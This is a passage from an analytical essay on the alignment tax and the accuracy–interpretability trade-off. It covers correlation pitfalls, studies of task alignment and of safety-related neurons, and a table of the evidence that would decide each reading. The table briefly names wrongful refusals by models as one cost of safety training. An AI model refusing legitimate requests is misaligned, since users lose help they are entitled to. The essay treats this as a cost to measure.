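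But a correlation across models doesn't measure the tax. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 for capability and 40, 60 and 80 for safety. Safety training then raises every safety score by 10 and lowers every capability score by 3. The correlation is still 1, yet the tax is 3 points for every model. Similarly, the correlation of −0.88 shows that more capable models tend to contain more biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but not how much useful knowledge a model would lose if its developer removed the dangerous part.

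*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examined how well models identify the task a user wants done, using professional work and command-line tasks among others. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models on the professional tasks and 50% on the command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% on both, although the statistical evidence for it was weaker on the professional tasks. This form of alignment therefore depends only partly on capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may give different results.

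Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so no equivalent figure exists for interpretability. In the older debate, accuracy and interpretability are at least easier to separate. The number of lines in a points score doesn't depend on how many defaults it predicts correctly, so an analyst can measure the two separately. Whether people understand the score is harder to measure, as it is for any model.

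### What evidence would decide each reading

Grote and Buchholz discuss a distinction between trade-offs that hold "in principle" and those that hold only "in practice". This resembles the distinction between the necessity and practice readings. Comparing existing systems cannot by itself show that a trade-off holds in principle.

Looking inside a model can suggest why a conflict arises. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained language models on preferences for harmless replies and, separately, for helpful ones. About 15,000 neurons were important for both. The paper changed the activity of these neurons, measured the effects on safety and helpfulness, and concluded that the alignment tax arises because the two goals need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. This mechanism is plausible for the models studied, but it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable,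 because a larger model, or one trained differently, might use separate neurons for each goal.

The table sets out what evidence would count for or against each reading in the two debates.

| Reading | Accuracy–interpretability trade-off | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the best system that meets the requirement must be worse | A proof that no readable model can match the best black box on a given problem would support it. One readable model that does match it on new cases would refute it for that problem. | A loss that persists across all known training methods and grows no smaller in larger models would support it without proving it. A safe model that keeps all the legitimate skills of the best possible unsafe one would refute it. |
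| Practice: the systems that teams build perform worse | Researchers would compare equally well-tuned models on many datasets and report the size of the gap. Where a person makes the final decision, they would also run a trial that measures outcomes. | Developers would compare models whose training differs only in the alignment step. They would use safety tests that do not simply track capability, and count wrongful refusals as well as lost skills. |
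| Resources: the safer system takes more time, labour or computing power | Teams would record the staff time and computing power they need before a readable model matches a black box. | Developers would record all the extra work and delay needed to reach the same capability safely, including inspections and pauses, and leave out work that an unsafe project would also need. |
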